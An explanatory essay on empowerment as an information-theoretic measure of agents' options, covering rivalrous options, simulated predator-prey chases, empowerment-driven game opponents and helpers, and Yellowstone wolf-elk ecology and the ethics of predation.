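# Conflicts among agents' empowerment: predators and prey, rivals and zero-sum options

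## What empowerment measures and how two agents' options come into conflict

Empowerment measures how much an agent, such as an animal, person, robot or program, can influence its own future. It is measured in bits, the unit of information in information theory. Computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire introduced it in 2005. Researchers have since used it to explain why organisms behave sensibly when they have no particular goal, to control robots that have no task, and to design AI systems that assist people.

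Much of the work on empowerment concerns a single agent, or an agent and one helper. When several agents share a world, one agent's options often grow only as another's shrink. When an elk escapes a wolf, for example, the elk survives and the wolf goes hungry. Anyone who wants to promote empowerment in general therefore has to decide whose to promote, and needs a good reason for that choice.

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for one quantity that could guide any organism in any surroundings. They noticed that very different advantages all give an organism more options. Sugar lets a bacterium live longer and so reach more places, rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more things to do. Players of the board game Othello had likewise found that it usually helps to have more legal moves than the opponent. But counting actions doesn't work as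 a general measure, because several actions can have the same result and one action can have several possible results. So the researchers used Claude Shannon's theory of communication and treated the agent's body and surroundings as a channel. The agent sends a message by acting and reads it back later through its senses.

### From actions to bits

The basic quantity is mutual information, which is how much an observer learns about one thing, on average, from seeing another. Suppose that an agent goes left or right with equal chances, and an observer who sees only where it ended up has to work out which way it went. If the place always gives the choice away, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the place gives no clue, it is 0. With A for the agent's actions and S for the state that it senses later,

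$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

H(S), the entropy of S, is the uncertainty about where the agent will end up before its action is known. H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once its action is known. The difference is how much uncertainty the agent's choice removes. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes this as a combination of variety and controllability, and an agent needs both. For example, pressing the button on a lottery machine can lead to many outcomes, but the person who presses it can't control which one occurs.

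Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action, and so on its habits. Klyubin and colleagues removed that dependence by taking the largest value that any pattern of action could produce:

$$\text{Empowerment} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$$

Here p(a) is the probability of each action, or each sequence of n actions, and S is the agent's sensor reading at the end of the sequence. Shannon called this maximum the channel capacity. It depends only on how the agent's actions affect its sensor reading, so it describes the agent's situation, not its character. In their survey *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress that the agent need never take the actions available to it.

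When every action has one certain result, knowing the action removes all uncertainty about the outcome, so H(S | A) is zero and the mutual information equals H(S). Entropy is highest when all possible outcomes are equally likely, and for k equally likely outcomes it is log₂ k. An agent that can bring about any one of k outcomes with certainty therefore has log₂ k bits of empowerment, which is 1 bit for two outcomes, 2 bits for four and 3 bits for eight. Each doubling adds one bit, so going from two outcomes to four adds as much empowerment as going from eight to sixteen.

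An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same result has log₂ 1, or zero, bits of empowerment. A two-way switch gives its user 1 bit if it is reliable, but only about 0.53 bits if it ends up in the wrong position one time in ten. Death reduces empowerment to zero. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, suggest this as the natural way to include a predator in the calculation, since all of an agent's actions have the same effect once the predator has eaten it.

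### Horizon, sensor and habit

The formula leaves some choices open, including the horizon, which is the number of steps ahead over which the agent's actions count. On an open grid, an agent that can stay put or move to one of four neighbouring cells has five possible positions after one step, 13 after two and 61 after five, so its empowerment is 2.32, 3.70 and 5.93 bits respectively. Walls lower these figures only if they stand within the horizon. Salge and colleagues point out that with a one-step horizon, an agent in a locked room whose walls are just over a step away scores the same as an agent in an open field.

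A very long horizon causes the opposite problem. Once an agent has time to get from anywhere to anywhere, every position scores alike, so the measure can't separate good positions from bad ones. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, found this at 32 steps in a small grid world. To address it, they add up the empowerment at many horizons and give the longer ones less weight. The modeller then doesn't have to pick a single horizon, but must still choose how quickly the weights fall.

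The other choice is the sensor, the part of the future state that counts in measuring the agent's influence. Turning a page with the left hand and turning it with the right are the same act if only the visible page counts, but different acts if the feeling in the hands counts too. Klyubin and colleagues showed the effect of this choice by placing a box that the agent could push on the open grid. When the sensor registered the box's position, five-step empowerment ranged from 5.93 bits far from the box to 7.79 bits close to it. When the sensor left out the box, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the agent could push the box just as well.

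The original definition uses the agent's own sensor, so influence that the agent can never perceive does not count. Later researchers often use the state of the world instead. One reason, given in the online essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, is that an agent could otherwise score well by standing in front of a mirror, where it sees every movement it makes.

A third choice is whether to maximise at all. *Effective empowerment* is the same information computed for how the agents actually act, without the maximisation. Someone who can reach eight rooms but only ever visits two of them, equally often, has 3 bits of empowerment and 1 bit of effective empowerment. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) introduced the term because an AI system that learns by watching people has samples of what they do, but not of the behaviour that would maximise the information.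 *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) also uses it as a computable substitute for empowerment, in an assistant built on a language model.

Maximum and effective empowerment are easy to confuse. Having a key to a locked room increases an agent's maximum empowerment, but on the strict definition of effective empowerment, a key that its owner never uses adds nothing. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) explains effective empowerment with two agents in locked rooms, and says that the one with a key has more of it even if that agent chooses to stay.

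### A door and a lamp

Two agents, A and B, live at opposite ends of a building, and each has two rooms of its own. A wing of six more rooms lies between them, and its single door can be open to A's side or B's side, but never both. Assume that each agent senses which room it is in and has time to get to any room open to it. The agent whose side the door is open to can reach eight rooms and has 3 bits of empowerment, while the other can reach two rooms and has 1 bit.

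The wing is a rivalrous option, one that an agent can have only if another lacks it. If the door moves from A's side to B's, A loses 2 bits, B gains 2 bits, and the total stays at 4. Game theorists call this kind of conflict constant-sum, or zero-sum, because one side's gain equals the other's loss.

Rivalry does not guarantee a constant sum. Suppose someone builds a wall through the middle of the wing and gives each agent three of the six rooms. Each now reaches five rooms and has 2.32 bits, so the total rises to 4.64 bits. The numbers of rooms open to A and B still add up to ten, but because empowerment is logarithmic, an extra room adds more bits for an agent that has few rooms. If someone bricks up the wing instead, the total drops to 2 bits. Whether a conflict is constant-sum therefore depends on which alternatives are being compared and on whether one counts rooms or bits.

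A lamp, by contrast, can raise both agents' empowerment. Imagine that A and B share a dark hall in which each can tell only two places apart, and that with the light on each can tell eight apart. Each agent's empowerment rises from 1 bit to 3, though neither walks any further than before. The gain comes through the sensor, since eyes in the dark register none of the effects of an agent's actions. A's use of the light also leaves no less of it for B.

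Salge and colleagues report that when two simulated agents in a shared environment each pursue their own empowerment, the result sometimes resembles a zero-sum game and sometimes leaves both with high empowerment. They also report cases where the agents settle into something like the equilibria of game theory.

Some rivalry is to be expected in general, because the actions of two agents in one environment all have to pass through the same next state of the world, which Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv call a choke point in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*. If that state can take only four values, the two agents together can put at most 2 bits into it, however many actions they have. They can divide those bits in various ways, but in general only one of them can have its own maximum. One exception is when each agent controls a separate part of the state, so that neither gets in the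 other's way. Agents who act clumsily can also both end up with less than the limit allows. Capdepuy and colleagues derive this for a simple model with a single time step, in which both agents perceive the whole state.

### Whose empowerment to raise

An agent that controls the lamp or the door might want to raise its own empowerment (an egoistic maximiser), that of one other agent (an altruistic maximiser), or some combined total. A switches the lamp on whichever aim it has, because doing so serves all of them. A opens the door to itself if it is an egoistic maximiser, and to B if it is an altruistic maximiser on B's behalf. If A wants the highest total, it has no reason to prefer either choice, because the total is 4 bits either way. Adding is only one way to combine the empowerment of several agents.

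*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* attributes the difference between a selfish and an altruistic AI system to replacing the system's own empowerment with that of others. The essay adds that such an altruistic agent follows a form of the Golden Rule, since it does for the other what it would want done in the other's place, provided that it were selfish there or looked far enough ahead. This works when a helper serves one person, but a helper in charge of the door has to imagine itself in two people's places, and it would want opposite things in each.

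Such a helper is appealing because it doesn't need to know what anyone wants. Most work on assistance has the machine infer a person's goals from their behaviour and then pursue them. But people act inconsistently and change their minds, and a machine that gets the goal slightly wrong can do serious damage. A wider range of options is useful for most goals, so an assistant could try to widen a person's options and leave the goals to them. *AvE* (2020), short for "assistance via empowerment", was an early version of this idea. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) proposed that a robot use empowerment to look after both itself and its human partner, without having to understand a word such as "harm". They meant this as a secondary guide for a robot that already has a job to do, and said explicitly that it was not a complete ethics.

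Not knowing the agents' goals is a bigger problem when they have to share a door. A human mediator would ask A and B what they want the rooms for, and would easily decide for A if A needed them for a sick child and B wanted somewhere to pace. An assistant that goes by empowerment alone would have no reason to favor either, because each claim is worth 2 bits.

Effective empowerment recovers a little of the missing information. If B never goes into the wing even when the door is open, opening the door adds nothing to B's score. But habits are an unreliable guide to what an option is worth, since B may keep to two rooms because it has never had more.

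### Arbitrary winners

Some agent has to get the door, and there may be a good reason for it to be A. An *arbitrary winner* is an agent favoured because of a feature that gives no reason to favour it, such as a measurement choice, a head start or a label. Several features could produce an arbitrary winner, and small changes to the building show how each could do so.

Strength is the most familiar way to settle the conflict, but it explains the outcome without justifying it. If A is faster or can hold the door against B, and each maximises only its own empowerment, A will end up in the wing unless someone intervenes.

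The choice of horizon can also determine which option scores higher, though less visibly. Suppose that all six rooms lie within five steps of A and more than five steps from B. At a horizon of five steps, opening the door to A gives a total of 4 bits and opening it to B gives 2, because B's gain comes too late to count. At a long enough horizon, the two totals are equal again. The short horizon may be right when speed matters enough, but a modeller who picked five steps to save computing time can't justify it on those grounds.

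The sensor has a similar effect. If the modeller records A's position room by room, but B's only as "first room, second room or wing", then B has three distinguishable outcomes, or 1.58 bits of empowerment, when the door is open to it. The total is now higher with the door open to A (4 bits) than with it open to B (2.58 bits) because the modeller recorded A's position in more detail.

A designated beneficiary is an agent that an assistant has instructions to serve. If the assistant works for A, it gives A the door and ignores B's loss. There is some case for this, since A may have paid for the assistant, and most people accept that a lawyer or a nurse owes more to some people than to others. It is less clear that such a duty justifies shutting a third party out of six rooms.

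The effect of the number of agents is the hardest to judge. Suppose a third agent, C, moves in with B and shares B's two rooms, and neither gets in the other's way. Total empowerment is 7 bits when the door is open to their side and 5 when it is open to A's. Many people would accept this difference, since it is worse for two agents to lose options than for one. But that argument needs a settled way to count agents, and *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* treats agency as fluid, so that an organisation is an agent and so, in a sense, is each half of a brain. If B and C always move as a pair, and the modeller counts the pair as one agent, their side has 3 bits with the door and 1 without, and the contest with A is a tie again.

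## Simulated chases between predator and prey

The loser of a chase can lose every option it has, whereas the loser in the building still had two rooms after the door changed sides. A modeller can calculate both animals' empowerment at every step of a simulated chase, by hand if the simulation is simple enough.

### A prey in a corner

A prey animal on the same kind of grid as before can stay put or move to one of four neighbouring cells. In the open, this gives it 2.32 bits of empowerment one step ahead. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave the animal where it was, so three outcomes remain and its empowerment is 1.58 bits.

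A predator now stands on one of the corner's two exits. The predator moves after the prey, also one cell per turn, and catches it whenever it can reach it. This happens if the prey stays put, bumps into a wall or walks into the predator. The prey escapes only through the other exit, which is two moves from the predator. The prey can therefore bring about two outcomes, "caught" and "escaped", which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. Once caught, it has 0 bits.

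The 1 bit is odd because it counts capture as an outcome the prey can choose, just as it counts escape. The option of getting eaten is of no use to an animal, but the formula doesn't account for how useful an outcome is. Leaving capture out of the count doesn't help, because the prey would then have only one outcome. Since log₂ 1 is 0, an animal with one way to escape would have the same empowerment as a dead animal.

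The figure also depends on whether the sensor registers where the prey is caught. If "caught in the corner" and "caught at the exit" count as different outcomes, the prey has three outcomes and 1.58 bits, the same as with no predator. The predator lowers the one-step score only if the modeller treats every capture as the same state.

The predator reduces the prey's empowerment more over a longer horizon, by 0.58 bits one step ahead and by 1 bit two steps ahead. In two moves, a prey alone in the corner can reach six cells, which is 2.58 bits. With the predator in pursuit, it has three possible outcomes, two safe cells and capture, which is 1.58 bits. A prey that maximises its own empowerment will keep out of corners and away from predators. Salge and colleagues describe this as a natural drive to avoid death, since death has the lowest possible empowerment.

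### What a meal is worth

The effect of a meal on a predator's empowerment can depend on how many steps ahead empowerment is measured. One step ahead, a predator on open ground has five moves and 2.32 bits of empowerment, whether or not it has just eaten. Suppose it will starve after ten steps and each meal adds ten more. Just beyond the tenth step, a predator that has caught nothing has 0 bits, while one that has eaten can still go anywhere within reach.

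The effect on a combined total is large. If both animals move in the same way on open ground, there is no other prey, and an escape is final, the totals (with the prey's empowerment first and the predator's second) are as follows.

| Steps ahead | The prey escapes | The predator catches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.32 + 2.32 = 4.64 bits | 0 + 2.32 = 2.32 bits |
| 5 | 5.93 + 5.93 = 11.86 bits | 0 + 5.93 = 5.93 bits |
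| 12 | 8.29 + 0 = 8.29 bits | 0 + 8.29 = 8.29 bits |

At horizons of one and five steps, total empowerment is higher if the prey escapes, because the predator appears to lose nothing by going hungry. At twelve steps the total is the same whether or not the predator eats, and any small advantage in movement breaks the tie. A predator that can also move diagonally reaches 625 cells in twelve steps, against the prey's 313, so the total is 9.29 bits if it eats and 8.29 if it doesn't. A helper that maximised the total would save the prey at a horizon of five steps but feed this predator at twelve.

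The answer changes back at a longer horizon of 35 steps. The same predator needs three meals to survive that long. Three living prey have a total of 33.90 bits of empowerment, while the predator that has eaten them has 12.30.

Only the horizon differs between these cases. A good argument against the five-step horizon is that it leaves out the reason the predator hunts. But that argument applies to every horizon too short to include the effects of the predator's hunger, and it gives no reason to prefer 12 steps to 35. Adding up many horizons with decreasing weights, as Schneider and colleagues did in their grid world, would make the result depend on how fast the weights decrease.

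### Keeping the other side guessing

A chase depends on how well each animal predicts the other, as well as on room to move. *Run-and-Tumble Escape in Pursuit-Evasion Dynamics of Intelligent Active Particles* (2025) explains that random movement helps a target escape a more athletic pursuer because the pursuer can't predict where the target will be, and so can't adjust its course early.

This kind of unpredictability raises H(S | A), the uncertainty left once the agent's action is known. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an agent's empowerment falls as its outcomes become harder to predict, but can stay high if the other agents behave regularly or submissively. The paper, a research agenda, names predator and prey as a natural setting for such questions.

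The effect can be strong in the last moment of a chase. Suppose that the prey dodges left or right while the predator lunges left or right, and that each senses only whether the predator catches the prey. If the prey always dodges left, the predator's choice of side determines the result, so the predator has 1 bit of empowerment. If the prey dodges at random, either lunge has an even chance of success, so the predator has 0 bits. Likewise, the prey has 0 bits if the predator lunges at random.

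Two predictable animals therefore have a combined empowerment of 2 bits, while two unpredictable ones have none. The conflict isn't constant-sum in bits, even though the predator eats exactly when the prey dies. A helper that maximized total empowerment would make both animals predictable. That doesn't seem like a good way to settle a chase, since the total is the same whether the prey is caught or escapes.

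Salge and colleagues explain that most work calculates empowerment for an agent that fixes its whole sequence of moves in advance and observes the result only at the end. Real prey watch the predator and change course, so they can have more influence over a long chase than this calculation measures.

### An agent that runs away

The first of three experiments in which options drive the behaviour comes from Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. The computation needed to calculate empowerment exactly grows exponentially with the horizon, so they trained neural networks to estimate it in larger worlds. One network generates sequences of actions, and another infers from the starting point and end point which actions led from one to the other. The more accurately it can infer them, the more information the end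 point carries about the actions. In rooms small enough for the exact calculation, both methods found the highest empowerment in the same places.

Mohamed and Rezende simulated the chase with two spheres rolling on a surface with friction. The agent controlled the force on one sphere, and the other, the predator, followed it. The agent's only goal was to reach states of high empowerment. These lay away from the predator, so the agent learned to escape. The paper shows traces of the two paths but doesn't report how often the predator caught the agent.

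In the simulation, capture moves the agent to a random place instead of killing it, and the chase continues from there. This probably explains why capture lowers empowerment here, since the random new position carries no information about the agent's earlier actions. Capture adds noise in this case, whereas in the corner example it reduces the number of outcomes. Either effect is enough to make an empowerment maximiser flee, so the experiment doesn't require the agent to have anything like a life to lose.

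The calculation doesn't include any empowerment for the predator, which never gets hungry and only makes some places worse for the agent. Flowing lava has the same role in another of their experiments, in which the agent learns to protect itself by building a wall. This treatment is appropriate for an agent that maximises only its own empowerment, since its predator is just a hazard to it. But the agent's escape doesn't show that the prey had the better claim. If the experimenters had computed the predator's empowerment and given it a need for food, the same method could have produced a hunter.

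### An opponent that takes options away

A computer game often needs an enemy that behaves sensibly in situations its designers never planned for. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, built one that acts to reduce the player's empowerment while raising its own. At each turn it picks the action with the highest expected score:

$$\text{Score} = 0.5\,E_{\text{opponent}} - 0.5\,E_{\text{player}} + 0.1\,T$$

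The two E terms are the opponent's and the player's empowerment, three steps ahead. T is transfer empowerment, the influence that the opponent's actions can have on what the player senses. Its small positive weight keeps the opponent in positions from which it can interfere. The researchers call the method coupled empowerment minimisation. Guckelsberger and Salge had earlier used the same framework, with a plus sign in front of the player's empowerment, to make a friendly companion.

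The short horizon caused the same problem here as it did with the starving predator. In many games a wounded character moves as well as a healthy one until it dies, so a wound doesn't reduce its options over three steps. The researchers therefore made actions fail more often as health falls. At half health, an action is half as likely to have its normal effect. They note that a long enough horizon would make this rule unnecessary.

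The researchers tested the opponent in three small dungeons. In the first, a wall with narrow gaps separates the two characters, and the opponent can shoot. With the standard weights, the opponent stayed in its own half and killed the player only if the player came in. When the researchers raised the weight on the player's loss of empowerment to 1 and cut the weight on the opponent's own empowerment to 0.1 or less, the opponent left its safe position to hunt the player.

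The second dungeon was a platform surrounded by lava. An opponent that could only walk went up to the player and blocked its way. One that could push shoved the player into the lava and then blocked every route back. The researchers next gave the opponent the power to heal the player, which one would not expect an enemy to use. It still pushed the player into the lava, but when the player was close to death, it healed the player just enough to stay alive and never enough to get back to the platform.

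The formula explains this behaviour. A living player is something the opponent can still affect, like the movable box that raised an agent's empowerment on the open grid, so the player's death would lower the opponent's own score. When the researchers reduced the weight on that score, the opponent let the player die. A hungry wolf would have no such reason to keep an elk alive, since it needs the meat. This opponent doesn't eat, and most of the hostility in the game comes from the minus sign that the designers put in front of the player's empowerment.

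One version of the second dungeon did include a rivalrous option, a single health-restoring tile that the researchers placed in the middle of the platform. When the opponent's health was nearly gone, it took the tile, pushing the player off if necessary. The opponent could have had a reason to fight for the tile even if it placed no weight on the player's loss.

In the third dungeon, the opponent could make distant turrets shoot arrows by stepping on certain tiles, and it chose the turret that would hit the player. At full health it eventually came out to attack the player directly, but at half health it stayed back and shot from a distance. Its caution depended on its health as well as on its weights.

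The researchers observed these results in selected games, which they recorded on video. They did not measure how often the opponent won or what human players thought of it. They also programmed the opponent to treat the player's moves as random, so its predictions don't account for the player running away, as prey would. They suggest that a better opponent would predict the player's moves by assuming that they maximise the player's own empowerment.

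### A helper that takes the prey's side

In the third experiment, the options that count are those of a third agent, separate from the pursuer and the learner. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer and colleagues (2021) trained helpers to increase the choices of another agent, the leader, without knowing its goals. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which behaviour earns it the most reward. The helper earns more reward when the leader can reach more future states. If each of the leader's actions has only one possible result, this is close to rewarding the helper for the leader's empowerment, which is the logarithm of the number of states the leader can reach.

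One of their tests was a game of tag in which pursuers chased the leader. The helpers learned to protect the leader without being told that the leader's goal was to escape.

This suggests that an altruistic maximiser can be useful to the agent it serves, even when opponents are present. It leaves open whether the leader should be the one to get the help, since the pursuers also have an aim, which the helpers frustrate whenever they prevent a capture. The researchers decided this when they chose the leader as the agent whose choices count, just as someone who hires a bodyguard decides whom the bodyguard will protect.

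Counting the pursuers' choices too might not change much in this game of tag. The pursuers don't starve, and they can move just as freely after a failed chase as after a successful one. If capture restricts the leader's movement at all, a total over all the players favours the leader, for the same reason that the five-step total favoured the prey. To give the pursuers a stake in catching the leader, the designers would have to add hunger and extend the horizon far enough to include its effects.

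### Pursuit without empowerment

More recent pursuit experiments often give the two sides opposite goals directly. In *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025), one drone tries to intercept another, which tries to delay interception as long as possible. The drones take turns learning, each training against fixed versions of its opponent. Each is penalized for leaving the arena but gains nothing if its opponent leaves. The game is therefore not quite constant-sum, and neither drone has a reason to drive the other out of bounds.

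Agents can still learn to reduce an opponent's options as a tactic. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three pursuers that learned to split up, push their target towards the edges of the arena and block its escape routes. One would speed up for a first attempt while the other two approached more slowly, ready for a second. They rarely surrounded the target, and a pursuer that tried alone usually failed. The edges help these drones as the corner helped the predator on the grid. But the drones close off escape routes to catch the target, whereas the opponent in the dungeon treats the player's lack of options as a goal in itself.

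Prey can also have to give up some freedom of movement to be safer. In *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (2026), simulated prey learned to face the same way as their neighbours whether or not predators were present, but they moved closer together only when predators were there. On a grid where two animals can't share a cell, moving closer together would leave each animal fewer next moves. A prey that maximised its empowerment over one or two steps might therefore stay out of the herd, even if joining would improve its chance of survival. Over a longer horizon, survival would matter more to its empowerment than the lost moves.

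Researchers have also extended empowerment to groups. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) studied a pair of agents joined by a tendon and a flock whose movement can be controlled. They found that empowerment led each group to organise itself in characteristic ways. Neither test involved a chase. Before adding a predator to the flock, a modeller would have to decide whether to include it in the group whose empowerment counts.

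## Predation in the wild and whether to side with the prey

Wild predators shrink their prey's options by killing some animals and frightening others. The animals they kill lose all their options, while the survivors spend time watching, hiding and avoiding good feeding places. Biologists long counted only the deaths, which are easier to observe. The effect of fear is hard to separate from the effect of killing, because where predators are common they also kill many of the prey's young.

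### Fear without killing

Zanette and colleagues (2011), in *Perceived Predation Risk Reduces the Number of Offspring Songbirds Produce per Year*, separated the two effects in wild song sparrows on small islands off British Columbia, where predators normally take at least half of the birds' offspring. The researchers protected every nest with an electric fence and netting, and used video cameras to confirm that no predator got in. They then played recordings of predators such as hawks, owls and raccoons to twelve females, and recordings of harmless animals such as geese and seals to twelve others. They matched the sounds, for example by pairing a raven's caw with a goose's honk. The recordings played every few minutes, day and night, for four days out of every eight throughout the 130-day breeding season.

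The females that heard predators produced 40% fewer offspring that year. They laid fewer eggs, a smaller share of the eggs hatched, and more of the nestlings died. Their behaviour helps to explain the loss, since they nested in denser, thornier vegetation, sat on their eggs for shorter periods and brought food less often. Their nestlings were also lighter and colder. The experiment covered only 24 females and one season, but the cameras recorded the fate of every egg and nestling, so unseen predation can't explain the difference.

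A nestling that dies loses all the options it would have had, but if a sparrow lays fewer eggs, no young bird loses options. The effect on the mothers is harder to judge. A recording of a hawk blocks no route, so a mother's empowerment over the next few minutes probably does not change, though her effective empowerment will be lower if fear keeps her to fewer places. If the hawk is real, her empowerment falls too, because leaving the nest might kill her.

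Fear can also stop animals from using options they still have. The Wildlife Society reports that when Zanette's group gave sparrows extra food, those living among many predators did not raise many more young. Zanette says the birds were too busy watching for predators. Zanette and Clinchy (2017) note that biologists have traditionally blamed such losses on food shortages.

### Wolves and elk in Yellowstone

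Yellowstone National Park, in the western United States, is the best-known place to study these effects in large animals. A government hunting campaign wiped out the park's wolves by the 1920s, and biologists began bringing them back in 1995. The wolves mainly hunt elk, a large deer.

Most hunts fail. MacNulty, Stahler and colleagues report in *The Challenge of Understanding Northern Yellowstone Elk Dynamics after Wolf Reintroduction* that wolves' success rate against elk rarely exceeds 20%, and is below 10% against adults. About half of the elk that wolves kill are calves. Of 640 adult females that wolves killed between 1995 and 2011, 89% were more than ten years old.

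How much a wolf disempowers an elk by killing it depends on what would otherwise have happened to the elk, because disempowerment is a loss relative to a stated alternative. If an old elk would have starved the same winter, the wolf took a few months of options from it, or nothing if the loss is measured at a horizon of several years. A healthy calf may lose most of a lifetime, but researchers don't know how many of the calves that wolves kill would have survived their first year. When biologists tracked 151 newborn calves between 2003 and 2005, wolves caused 14–17% of the deaths, and bears killed far more.

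Wolves' effect on the whole herd is just as uncertain. Observers counted 19,045 elk in January 1994 and 3,915 in 2013, about four-fifths fewer. The December 1994 count was already 2,254 lower than January's, three months before the first wolves left their pens. Hunters outside the park then killed between 940 and 2,465 elk in each late-season hunt from 1995 to 2002, mostly females in their most fertile years. MacNulty and colleagues have little doubt that wolves contributed to the decline, but they consider how much unsettled. According to the National Park Service, the herd began to grow again after 2013.

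Scientists also disagree about what fear does to elk. In *Predation Risk Affects Reproductive Physiology and Demography of Elk*, Creel, Christianson and colleagues (2007) measured progesterone, a hormone that sustains pregnancy, in 1,495 dung samples from five winter ranges. Where there were more wolves per elk, progesterone was lower and there were fewer calves per adult female. The researchers acknowledged that this was only a correlation. Creel, Winnie and Christianson later looked for the mechanism in *Glucocorticoid stress hormones and the effect of predation risk on elk reproduction*, and found no sign of chronic stress, according to Yellowstone Insider (2009). The rival explanation was hunger, since elk that hide in forests find less to eat than those in open meadows.

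Middleton, Kauffman and colleagues (2013), in *Linking anti-predator behaviour to prey demography reveals limited risk effects*, followed wolves and elk at the same time and found much smaller effects. Elk moved more and became more watchful when wolves came within a kilometre. But such encounters happened only once every nine days even in high-risk areas, and elk that met wolves more often were no thinner and no less likely to be pregnant. Kohl, Stahler and colleagues (2018), in *Diel predator activity drives a dynamic landscape of fear*, suggest that this is because elk use dangerous places when wolves are inactive, and so keep the option of using them.

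The sparrow result therefore doesn't carry over directly to elk. The sparrows heard a predator every few minutes on the days when the recordings played, and they couldn't move their eggs. Fear may still harm other large prey. Gehr, Hofer and colleagues found in *Evidence for nonconsumptive effects from a large predator in an ungulate prey?* (2018) that the precautions a wild hoofed species took against a predator lowered its survival.

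### The dispute over the vegetation

Wolves may also affect animals they never hunt. Elk eat the shoots of young willows and aspens, so with fewer or warier elk, the trees may grow taller and provide nest sites for birds and food for beavers. Ecologists call this indirect effect a trophic cascade. If it is strong, the options that birds and beavers gain can count in favor of wolves, along with the wolves' own options.

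Ripple, Beschta and colleagues (2025), in *The strength of the Yellowstone trophic cascade after wolf reintroduction*, estimated that the average volume of willow crowns grew by about 1,500% between 2001 and 2020. They calculated volume from measured height, which had roughly doubled from 92 to 192 centimetres, using a formula that raises height to the power of about 3.25. Under this formula, a plant that doubles in height has more than nine times the volume. They first ranked the effect above 82% of the cascades in a worldwide comparison and later corrected the figure to 98%.

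In *Flawed analysis invalidates claim of a strong Yellowstone trophic cascade* (2025), MacNulty, Cooper and colleagues called the method circular. The formula's developers had calculated volume partly from height, so the volumes add no evidence beyond the heights. The critics also argued that heavily browsed willows don't have the domed shape the formula assumes, and that the analysis left out the effect of human hunting on elk. Only three of the 22 plots that researchers measured in 2020 had measurements from 2001.

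Ripple replied, in Spalding's *Yellowstone's Wolves And The Controversy Racking Ecologists Right Now* (2025), that field measurements support the formula. He said the cascade is strong in many places and weaker where there are many bison. A taller willow usually has a larger crown, so converting height to volume is not wrong in itself. The mismatched plots are a more serious problem, because they would affect the result even if Ripple and colleagues had reported only height.

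The heights came from a 20-year experiment by Tom Hobbs and David Cooper, who is one of the critics. They varied browsing with fences and the water supply with simulated beaver dams. Their team explains in *Hot off the press* that streams that lost their beavers a century ago had cut deeper and left the ground too dry for willows, so reduced browsing was not enough for a rapid recovery. The Ecological Society of America's *Apex predators not a quick fix for restoring ecosystems* (2024) calls the grassland that replaced the willows an alternative state that resists change even after the predators return.

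A similar dispute concerns aspens. Painter, Beschta and Ripple (2025), in *Changing aspen stand structure following large carnivore restoration in Yellowstone*, linked new growth to the return of large carnivores. MacNulty, Brice and colleagues objected in *Overstating trophic cascade strength following large carnivore restoration in Yellowstone*. Cockerill (2026) reports in *Yellowstone Wolves' Forest Revival Was Overstated, Scientists Say* that a recalculation cut the estimated increase in saplings from 152-fold to 17.5-fold. The lower figure is still large, but it doesn't measure how much of the growth is due to wolves.

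### Taking predators away

Yellowstone also provides some evidence of what happens when people side with the prey. MacNulty and colleagues report that elk multiplied after people removed wolves and cougars in the early twentieth century. Between 1920 and 1968, managers and hunters shot, trapped or moved tens of thousands of elk because they thought the herd was too large. After the park stopped this policy, elk numbers rose to a record in 1994.

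Food also limits prey numbers. In the severe winter of 1988–89, after a summer of drought and fire, only 16% of the calves that researchers tracked survived, compared with 86–94% in other winters around that time. The weather and fires probably explain most of those deaths. The park had no wolves then, so a herd can lose most of its calves without them. UC Santa Cruz's *What happens to ecosystems when you restore iconic top predators?* (2025) summarises a review of more than 170 studies. The review found that food and habitat usually limit the numbers of deer, elk and moose more than predators do, and that human activity has more effect than large carnivores.

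In the short term, removing wolves seems to give elk more options, because more elk are alive and each can safely go to more places. In the longer term, the gain depends on whether their food lasts. Removing wolves also affects other species. UC Santa Cruz reports that large carnivores reduce the numbers of smaller ones by about 18% on average, and that pronghorn have benefited where this meant fewer coyotes. Removing wolves could therefore harm pronghorn, but it could help cougars, since wolves steal cougars' kills and sometimes kill the cougars themselves, as Live Science reports in *'System in flux'* (2026).

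### Suffering as a reason to intervene

The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues in *The Meat Eaters* (2010) and *The Moral Problem of Predation* (2016) that people have a reason to reduce predation if they can do so without causing worse harm. Most people accept that it is wrong to make an animal suffer for no good reason, because suffering is bad for the animal. Suffering is just as bad for an elk when a wolf causes it as when a person does. Nobody can blame the wolf, but people can have a reason to prevent harm that is no one's fault.

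McMahan accepts that removing predators could cause worse harm, since plant-eating animals might multiply and starve, and that people know too little to intervene safely now. He imagines more gradual changes, in which plant-eaters replace carnivorous species as those die out, or genetic changes turn the carnivores' descendants into plant-eaters. He also points out that people face a more immediate choice, because they are already driving species to extinction and have to decide which to save. In his view, if a predatory species could disappear without upsetting its ecosystem, the suffering it causes would be a reason against saving it.

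This argument would lose much of its force if wolves killed instantly, without pain or fear. It would keep some, because death deprives an elk of the good things in its future. But McMahan holds in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) that death is usually a smaller loss for an animal than for a person, because an animal's mind connects it less closely to its own future. A concern for options gives a different answer, because an elk loses as much empowerment in a painless death as in an agonizing one, and loses none from pain that doesn't limit where it can go.

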